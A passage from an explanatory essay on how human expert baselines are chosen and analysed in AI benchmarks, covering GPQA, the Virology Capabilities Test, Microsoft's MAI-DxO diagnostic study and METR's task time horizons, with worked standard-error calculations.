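People often mix up the human baselines for GPQA. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page lists a baseline of 69.7% and credits it to the original paper, but the figure appears to be OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* shows models' scores on Diamond, a subset of GPQA, next to the 65% that experts scored on the full collection.

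In 2024, the choice of expert score determined whether o1 came out ahead. Answering each question once, o1 scored 77.3%, which is higher than three of the four expert scores but lower than the 81%. It led OpenAI's recruits, who scored 69.7%, by about 7.6 points. Their score equals 138 correct answers out of 198, so they may have supplied one answer per question. If they did, and if o1's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, the standard error of the lead is about 4.4 points and the lead is not quite significant (p = 0.08). The lead also came from physics alone, where OpenAI reports 92.8% for o1, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry.

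Current models far exceed all four scores. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, and the company no longer runs it on new models.

At this level, errors in the answer key affect the scores. Experts who rechecked the Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with some of the writers' answers, and the researchers marked seven questions as unreliable. A model that answered the other 191 correctly and guessed on those seven would score about 97%, and to score higher it would have to match the writers' mistakes.

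### Virologists on questions from their own fields

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well people and models can troubleshoot laboratory problems. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio published it in 2025, and SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the group built it. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image.

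For the human baseline, virologists answered only questions from the areas in which they said they were expert. They had internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. These are the scores from 2025:

| | Score | Share of virologists it outperformed on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions from their own areas | 22.1% | |
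| OpenAI's o3, on the whole test | 43.8% | 94% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the whole test | 37.6% | 81% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the whole test | 33.6% | 75% |

Newer models score higher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the language model Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro for third among 13 models. Experts scored 21.1% on the same subset. With 101 questions, Beam's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so its exact rank means little, but its 31-point lead over the experts is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone.

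The Beam report uses exact-match scoring, which counts a partly correct answer as wrong, so the experts could have judged most individual statements correctly and still gotten about four-fifths of the questions wrong. If a question asks which of five statements are true, and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time, the expert will get all five right only 24% of the time.

The answer key reflects the agreement of a few virologists. SecureBio interprets the results as showing that models are good at identifying expert consensus and that individual experts are worse at it than expected. It also found a few cases where the models consistently disagreed with the key, and either the models or the experts could be wrong in these.

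### What matched questions can and cannot show

Giving each virologist different questions saves time and suits a field in which people specialize. It also favors the virologists, because the model gets no choice of topic. If a model still outscores them in their own specialties, the result is stronger than if it had outscored them on topics they rarely deal with. Researchers can use this design to estimate a model's average lead over specialists of this kind, but not from the scores in the table, because the models' scores cover all 322 questions. Only the last column compares each virologist with the model on the same questions.

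The virologists can't be ranked fairly by their scores because, like radiologists who read separate batches of cases, they answered different sets of questions. The model's score on each set gives some indication of its difficulty, but questions that are hard for a model may be easy for a person. The design also can't show how virologists would do outside their own areas. If only one person answers each question, researchers can't tell whether a wrong answer means that the question is hard for everyone or that this expert is weak.

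The share of experts a model outperforms is an awkward measure in this design because it depends on how many questions each person answers. Suppose every virologist has a true accuracy of 22% and a model has 44%, so the model is better than all of them. If answers are independent and ties count as half, the model will outscore about 77% of the virologists when each answers 5 questions, 90% when each answers 15, and more than 99% when each answers 60.

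It also depends on the number of virologists, which SecureBio's article does not give. If the percentages are the shares of virologists each model beat, with no ties, the only group sizes below 48 that fit all three are 16, 32 and 36. In a group of 16, 94% would mean one person did better than o3.

The average lead is easier to interpret, but it can be small. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) asked experts and 15 models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments. The experts scored about 20% and the models 14–26%. If each question had one expert answer and the experts' mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the best model's lead of about 6 points would have a standard error of about 3 points. This estimate doesn't account for differences between experts or the luck involved in being the best of 15 models. *SciPredict* does avoid one of GPQA's problems by recruiting its baseline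 experts separately from the people who built the benchmark.

### Analyzing a patchy set of answers

The Obuchowski–Rockette formulas given earlier assume that every reader judges every case. When experts answer different questions, a researcher can instead work with individual answers. Let $x_{jk}$ be 1 if expert $j$ answered question $k$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $m_k$ be the share of the model's attempts at that question that were correct. The model's lead on that answer is

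$$d_{jk} = m_k - x_{jk}$$

In this invented example, four experts each answer four of eight questions, and the model answers every question four times.

| Question | Model's correct runs | Experts' answers | Model's lead over each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | A right, D wrong | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | A wrong, D wrong | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | A wrong, B wrong | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | A wrong, B wrong | 1, 1 |
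| 5 | 1 of 4 | B right, C right | −0.75, −0.75 |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | B wrong, C wrong | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 7 | 0 of 4 | C right, D right | −1, −1 |
| 8 | 3 of 4 | C right, D wrong | −0.25, 0.75 |

The model scores 62.5% and the experts 37.5%, so the average lead is 0.25. The 16 leads are not independent, because a strong expert lowers four of them and a question that suits the model raises two. To allow for both, subtract 0.25 from each lead to get its deviation $e_{jk}$. Let $S_j$ be the sum of the deviations for expert $j$, and $T_k$ the sum for question $k$. With $N$ answers in total,

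$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_j S_j^2 + \sum_k T_k^2 - \sum_{j,k} e_{jk}^2}$$

Economists call this *two-way clustering*. Each answer's own deviation enters both of the other sums, so the last term corrects for counting it twice.

- The experts' sums are 1.25 for A, 0.5 for B, −2.25 for C and 0.5 for D. Their squares add up to 7.125.
- The questions' sums are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1.5, −2, 1, −2.5 and 0. Their squares add up to 15.
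- The squares of the 16 separate deviations add up to 8.5.

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{7.125 + 15 - 8.5}}{16} = 0.23$$

Treating all 16 answers as independent would have given a standard error of 0.18. With a standard error of 0.23, a lead of 0.25 is too small to show that the model is better. The formula also needs far more than four experts to be reliable, because it tends to understate the uncertainty in small groups.

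### Running the model more than once

The example already includes the model's variation between runs, since its runs disagree on five of the eight questions. A researcher can use that disagreement to estimate the variance of a single attempt at a typical question, which is 0.167 here. With $R$ runs of $K$ questions, this variance adds $0.167/(RK)$ to the squared standard error.

| Runs of the model | Standard error of its lead |
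|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 |

Extra runs remove only the model's own inconsistency. They don't provide new questions or new experts.

The same is true of GPQA Diamond. The UK AI Security Institute ran GPT-5.1 on it once, and the model scored 65.2%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times. If half of the variance in GPT-5.1's answers came from inconsistency between runs, 16 runs would lower the standard error to 2.5 points, and unlimited runs to 2.4. A researcher who treated the 3,168 answers from 16 runs as answers to different questions would calculate a standard error of 0.8 points.

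Averaging a model's score over several runs is also different from scoring its most common answer. OpenAI tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on Diamond both ways. It scored 73.3% with single attempts and 78.3% when OpenAI took its most common answer out of 64. The extra 5 points come from repeated attempts, so comparing the higher score with that of the average expert answering once would overstate the model's knowledge relative to the expert's. The comparison could still be useful to someone choosing between 64 cheap attempts and one expensive expert.

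### The same test with differently recruited people

None of these calculations corrects for recruiting the wrong people. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared 73 people with more than 40 configurations of language models on a linguistics task in which they decided whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, to no one in particular or to one specific person. Each person judged 48 of the dataset's 174 comments.

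Hartmann recruited some of the participants through the online platform Prolific and others from among local students who had done well in linguistics classes. All were women aged 20 to 27. The study produced several possible human baselines for the same task:

| | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited online, self-declared English-language experts | 41 | 68.5% |
| Recruited online, non-experts | 25 | 69.0% |
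| Best-performing half of the experts and students who passed an attention check | 20 | 78.5% |
| Local students | 7 | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the experts and students | 48 | 86.2% |
| Best individual | 1 | 95.7% |

The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%. That is 26 points above the experts recruited online, 14 points above the local students, and about a point below the best individual.

The label "expert" made no difference to scores online. Hartmann suspects that Prolific's category of "English language" did not clearly mean linguistics. The local students scored 12 points higher, although nearly all of them spoke English as a second language. There were only seven of them, and two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.104), so the study doesn't prove that local students are better at the task. Still, it shows that a researcher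 who had used only one of these groups could have reported a very different human baseline.

Picking the best-performing half after scoring also inflates the baseline. If everyone had a true accuracy of 69%, a score on 48 comments would have a standard error of up to 6.7 points, and the top half would average about 5 points too high by luck. Selecting people on one set of comments and scoring them on another avoids this, as it does when choosing the best radiologist.

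The best individual's set of comments also seems to have been unusually hard. On those comments alone, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89.9%, 6 points below the person.

### Checking the virology baseline against STREAM

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* turns several of these concerns into requirements. For each of its three items on human baselines, a model report can get half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for giving further details. Two of STREAM's eight authors work at SecureBio. The last column shows what SecureBio's article provides.

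| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit | SecureBio's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias | Describes the question writers, but not the number or qualifications of the people in the baseline |
| The results | Summary statistics | A margin of error, the reason for choosing these statistics, and differences from the AI's test | Gives the mean of 22.1% and explains the matched questions, but gives no margin of error |
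| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and the time they actually spent | Gives none of these |

A developer who copied only this information into a model report would score half a point out of three. Citing the benchmark's paper for the rest would not raise the score, because STREAM counts only what appears in the model report. This rule is meant to let outsiders find all the evidence in one place.

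The missing details could change how readers interpret the 22.1%. Virologists who had five minutes per question and a flat fee might score much higher with an hour and a bonus for correct answers. STREAM's model answer describes 15 hypothetical experts who had eight hours for the test, earned $200 an hour and could get up to $200 more for a high score. Afterward, 14 of them rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

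STREAM judges only how a human baseline is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for honestly describing a weak one, such as the scores of three unmotivated non-experts. It also allows developers to leave out a human baseline for reasons that include less capable models having already scored far above human experts, which is now true of GPQA Diamond. But STREAM warns that comparing each model only with other models can hide how capable they have all become.

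## Microsoft's diagnostic system against generalist physicians

A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, but a doctor has to ask questions and order tests to find out what is wrong. Microsoft researchers tried to measure that process in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) by turning 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) into step-by-step encounters. Their system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85.5% of them, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, has a noticeably stronger human baseline.

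### How an encounter works

The reports describe difficult cases that doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital discussed for teaching. The person or AI taking the test first reads two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils. At each turn, they can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

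A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case report and reveals only what the solver asks for. If the solver orders a test that the patient never had, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the solver was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

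A second model, the Judge, scores the solver's diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, since the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The Judge was OpenAI's o3, which also powered MAI-DxO in the main results, so it might have favored answers phrased like its own. To check, physicians at Microsoft regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the Judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought the Judge had been too strict.

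MAI-DxO is an *orchestrator*, a program that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The benchmark estimates what the visits and tests would cost.

### Why the human score rose

*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park [박], 2026) gives the figures that Microsoft announced with the *Science* paper. The 2025 row shows the inexpensive version of MAI-DxO, the basis for Microsoft's claim that the system is four times as accurate as physicians.

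| | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, NEJM cases, no reference works | 79.9% | 19.9% | 60 |
| 2026, NEJM cases, no reference works | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| 2026, NEJM cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026, emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 33 |

By October 2026, the claim had changed from "four times" to "more than twice as accurate" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The ratio fell because Microsoft now had a second set of results, from physicians who could look things up, not because the AI had got worse. The AI's 83% was 2.3 times these physicians' 36%.

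The closed-book score rose from 20% to 22%, which could easily be chance. The best of the 21 physicians in 2025 scored 41%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points between physicians, so the standard error of their average is about 2.4 points, before allowing for the choice of cases. The scoring rule also seems unchanged, since a 4 or 5 from the Judge still counts as correct on Nori and colleagues' web page *SDBench*.

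Park's report gives neither the number of physicians in the new comparison nor a margin of error. These omissions matter less than usual because the lead is so large, at 47 points. If Microsoft had tested only five physicians with web search, and they varied as much as the earlier group, sampling so few would add an uncertainty of about 14 points in either direction.

### Search engines and time

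In 2025, Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the NEJM cases are online and a physician could have looked up the answer. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* adds that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult.

Nori and colleagues wanted to measure physicians' unaided ability, and acknowledged that doctors at work can look things up. If the two groups in 2026 were otherwise alike, textbooks and web search added 14 points to physicians' scores, so the closed-book comparison overstated the AI's lead over working generalists by about that much. The 36% could be too high if some physicians came across the published cases while searching, or too low for doctors who would normally ask a colleague. It also doesn't show how well a physician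 would do with a language model.

The physicians' effort is harder to judge. The 2025 study set no time limit, but it asked them to finish as many cases as possible during the study period, which encourages speed. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case and completed about 36 cases each, roughly seven hours of work. Some would presumably have solved more with an hour per case.

The physicians' questions and tests would have cost an estimated $2,963 per case, compared with $2,396 for the version of MAI-DxO that scored 79.9%, so the AI's higher accuracy did not come simply from ordering more tests. Without the orchestrator, o3 would have cost $7,850 per case.

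### Different cases and several versions of the AI

Nori and colleagues scored the AI on all 304 cases but gave the physicians only the 56 most recent, in random order. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, which suggests that the physicians' cases were not unusually hard. The mismatch therefore probably made the AI's lead look slightly smaller.

A rough calculation shows how little chance could explain. Suppose the AI had also been limited to the 56 cases, and that all physicians had succeeded or failed on the same ones, which is the worst assumption for precision. The AI's score and the physicians' average would each have a standard error of 5.3 points from the choice of cases. Adding the 2.4 points from the choice of physicians gives

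$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{5.3^2 + 5.3^2 + 2.4^2} = 7.9$$

and a 95% interval for the 60-point lead of roughly 44 to 76 points.

Nori and colleagues developed MAI-DxO on the other 248 cases and ran nothing on the 56 until they had settled their methods. That is good practice, but the headline scores combine both sets. The 85.5% also comes from the most expensive of several versions, in which several panels work on a case in parallel and another panel picks the best answer, while physicians had only one attempt at each case.

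But these choices hardly affect the comparison with physicians, because plain o3 scored 78.6% with a short, generic prompt. Most of the lead over physicians seems to come from the language model. The choices matter more for claims about the MAI-DxO orchestrator. Without a budget limit, it raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, though it cut the cost of tests and helped weaker models more. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) likewise reports that results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the orchestrator's gains are limited in emergencies.

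Memorization probably doesn't explain the 2025 result. Most of the 56 cases were published after the models' training data ended, and the AI did no worse on them than on older cases. Newer models may have seen those cases in training, so repeating the check would require newer cases.

### Generalists on specialists' cases

Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but in practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. According to Park, the technology site TechCrunch made the same criticism of the 2026 comparison. The Virology Capabilities Test, by contrast, gave each virologist questions only from their own areas of expertise.

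Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because, they argue, the diagnoses span so much of medicine that no single doctor could master them all. They call the physicians' score a "first-order approximation" and ask whether such an AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team, which their data can't settle. Doctors eventually diagnosed all 304 cases, since otherwise there would be no published answer to score against. But they saw the actual patient, had more time and could consult one another, so their 100% isn't a usable baseline either.

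The journal also chooses cases because they are difficult and instructive, which can penalize doctors for sound medical habits. Suppose two diseases cause similar symptoms, but one is 100 times as common as the other in a clinic. A patient's test results are 20 times as likely with the rare disease as with the common one. In the clinic, the odds still favor the common disease 5 to 1, so a good generalist would name it first. In a test set where the two diseases appear equally often, the odds favor the rare one 20 to 1, and the same answer would nearly always be wrong.

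None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. A system that suspected rare diseases in patients with minor complaints, such as a cough, could do well on this benchmark and still cause a great deal of harm in a clinic.

On the emergency admissions, which were less exotic cases, physicians scored 47% and the AI's lead fell to 33 points. The lead was smaller again in a study of another system, MIRA, by Jakob Kather and colleagues at Heidelberg University Hospital. Feng (2026) reports in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* that the study used more than 500 real emergency cases, with a language model playing the patient. MIRA averaged 87.8%, and six physicians from several specialties scored 78.1%. If 78.1% is the average of the six, the lead of about 10 points is statistically significant for similar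 physicians only if the six scores had a standard deviation below about 9 points. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole change to the physicians' specialties, but a 10-point lead supports a much weaker claim than a 60-point lead.

At most, the Microsoft data show that, on difficult published cases in a text-based simulation, the AI names the right disease far more often than a generalist working alone, even one with textbooks and a search engine. They don't show that it outperforms specialists or hospital teams, or that it would do better with the patients generalists usually see.

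### The dispute over AI without doctors

Two months earlier, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) had made a much broader claim in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that AI working alone will probably soon give better care than doctors at five cognitive tasks, including taking a history, making a diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They also argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a doctor who steps in to correct it is likely to make the results worse. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they called this prospect "unsettling" but probable.

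John Whyte, the association's chief executive, objected that some of the studies they cited were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted their argument, according to comments in *WIRED* as reported by IT Home, a Chinese technology site. The association wants doctors to remain in charge of care. Both sides have interests in the outcome. The association represents doctors, and co-author Vinod Khosla backs OpenAI and co-author Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, according to Fitt Insider, a health-industry newsletter.

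Whyte's objection combines two separate problems, blinding and realism. Researchers can blind the graders in a simulation as easily as in a study of real patients. Realism determines whether the result carries over to the clinic. Microsoft's benchmark can be criticized as unrealistic even if its grading is sound.

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the *JAMA* article criticizes, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when somebody has already assembled the relevant facts. He doubts that patients can supply those facts unaided, and cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople prompted it. Microsoft's benchmark partly addresses this concern because the solver has to ask for information. But the Gatekeeper answers in clinical language from a report that doctors have already organized, whereas real patients forget things and describe them vaguely.

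Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in Wachter's newsletter with *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They argue that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's illness, and that one of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache". A real patient would presumably not have made that mistake. They also cite a study in which expert physicians rated Google's system AMIE favorably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints, compared with 50% for physicians. But that study was also a simulation, with actors playing the patients.

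Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI chatted with each patient and recommended treatment, then a physician who could see its advice made the final recommendation. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. For the kinds of visits in the study, this answers the complaint that AI does well only in simulations. It is weaker evidence that physicians spoil good advice, because they may not have read the AI's recommendations.

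Another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, tested an OpenAI model on real cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Because the model made its diagnoses after the patients had been treated, the study can't show whether its advice would have improved their outcomes.

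Microsoft is now working with the same hospital on a study that will compare MAI-DxO's recommendations for current patients with those of their doctors. The study should show whether MAI-DxO remains accurate when illnesses are ordinary and answers are incomplete. Testing the *JAMA* argument would require a separate trial comparing the health of patients treated by AI alone with that of patients treated by doctors who use AI.

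## METR's task timings and GDPval's blind comparisons

Having nine radiologists read the same 200 mammograms is affordable, but a software project or a business report can take hours or days, and few researchers can pay several experts to do every one. Two well-known evaluations of AI agents save money in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times a few people on each task and uses the times to measure the task's difficulty. OpenAI's GDPval collects one professional's work on each task, and other professionals judge whether the AI's work is better.

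### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's *time horizon* measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model usually works several times faster than people do.

The original suite had 170 tasks of three kinds:

| Tasks | Length | Source of the human time |
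|---|---|---|
| 66 single steps, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees, with three or four attempts per task |
| 97 longer tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors, or METR's own estimates for 21 tasks |
| 7 research problems in machine learning | 8 hours | Contractors with a fixed 8 hours |

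The contractors were professionals in these fields with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. Together, the employees and contractors spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts.

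On the 97 longer tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. Tasks with a measured time average just under four successes each, but some have only one. On the seven research problems, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model succeeds if it reaches their average score. These people were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised that average.

METR combines several people's times by taking their *geometric mean*, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ times. If three people need 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. The geometric mean suits these data because the times are roughly log-normal, meaning that people who take twice the typical time are about as common as people who take half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts the models' success better than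 the ordinary average does.

### Leaving out the failures

Kwa and colleagues count only successful attempts towards a task's length, because measuring how people's chance of success grows with time would take far more attempts, and because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to a model. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for no clear reason. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, since a stuck contractor could expect to earn more by moving on to another task.

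But the people who finish a hard task tend to be the fast ones, so dropping the others makes the task look shorter than it is. In an analysis of its own modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78 in the logarithm of the time. Suppose that the typical contractor needs 8 hours for a task, that times vary by this much, and that everybody stops after 8 hours. Half of them succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is

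$$8 \times e^{-0.78\sqrt{2/\pi}} = 4.3 \text{ hours}$$

METR would record the task as taking 4.3 hours, so a model that solved it half the time would get credit for little more than half of what it had done. The bias is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

The failures also matter because METR's measure never compares the model's success rate with people's, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't show that the model has caught up with people on 12-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' own time horizon by the method they use for models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

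*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, directly compares the success rates of the model and people to find the task length at which their curves cross. That length depends almost entirely on how hard the people tried. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves for Claude Opus 4.5 and people cross at 36 minutes, rather than the 444 billion minutes in the title.

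### Contractors and people who know the code

The contractors started each task without knowing the code, which makes everyday software work take much longer. Kwa and colleagues gave five recent problems from METR's own code to contractors and to the staff who maintained that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it.

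The AI agents' results on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

If the same ratio held everywhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. It probably doesn't, because part of the gap is the time it takes to learn unfamiliar code, which should be a smaller share of a longer project. Five problems from one organization are too few to determine how much smaller, but they do show that the choice of human can change a task's measured time by a larger factor than the one separating most models' time horizons from their predecessors'.

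### From timings to a horizon

METR runs each model on each task several times, typically six to eight, and fits a curve to the results. With $t$ for the task's human time, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 96% of four-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in success rate produce big changes in the horizon. If the model succeeded on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its 50% horizon would be about 17 hours.

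A model that succeeds half the time may be inconsistent on each task, or it may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. METR found both patterns in GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. So tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

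Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

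### What the bootstrap resamples

METR's confidence intervals come from a *hierarchical bootstrap*. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. For each model, METR does the following:

1. Draw families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family.
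3. Draw from the model's attempts at each chosen task.
4. Fit the curve again and record the horizon.

It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Starting with families makes sense because a model that can do one crossword can probably do the next, so two crosswords provide less evidence than two unrelated tasks.

The bootstrap treats each task's human time as if it were known exactly and does not resample people at any level. The intervals therefore show how much the horizon might change with other tasks and other attempts by the model, but not with other contractors.

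*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the missing uncertainty, which made the intervals only 14% wider. The timings are noisy, but errors on individual tasks largely cancel out across more than 200 tasks.

Errors that all tasks share do not cancel out. If the contractors as a group were slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be too long by a factor of 2.3.

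A simple model shows the role of the number of people. Let person $j$ take time $t_{jk}$ on task $k$, with

$$\log t_{jk} = \tau_k + r_j + \varepsilon_{jk}$$

where $\tau_k$ is the task's true length on the log scale, $r_j$ is how slow this person generally is and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is everything else. METR's 0.78 combines the last two. Suppose that $r_j$ accounts for half of the variance, so that its standard deviation is 0.55, and that 20 people each timed an equal share of the tasks. Even with unlimited tasks, the overall scale would have a standard error of $0.55/\sqrt{20} = 0.12$, so the horizons could easily be off by a factor of 1.3 either way.

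Two other biases have opposite effects. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. Noise in the times probably makes the horizons of the strongest models too high, because the longest task times are partly the result of overestimation. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. That cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR stresses that the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

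The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged, and in ErnestScribbler's variations the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

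### Horizons in 2026

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to about 230 tasks in January. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) with the old suite to 131 days with the new one.

By March the new suite was also becoming too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's time horizon as 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guessed than measured. METR's guesses are noisier than its timings, with about 80% of them within a factor of 4 of the true time.

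A handful of tasks could also change the result. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out tasks whose text is public, mostly because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that people would need far longer to finish, as well as more open-ended ones. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that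 take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Human baselines are hardest to get for these long tasks. One successful attempt at a week-long task costs a week's pay, and several people may fail first. If METR's estimates for such tasks are about as accurate as its earlier ones, a task it lists at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

The open-ended tasks raise a different problem because no program can score them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. When people judge the work, the baseline also depends on the judges, and GDPval relies entirely on human judges.

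### One professional's work for each task

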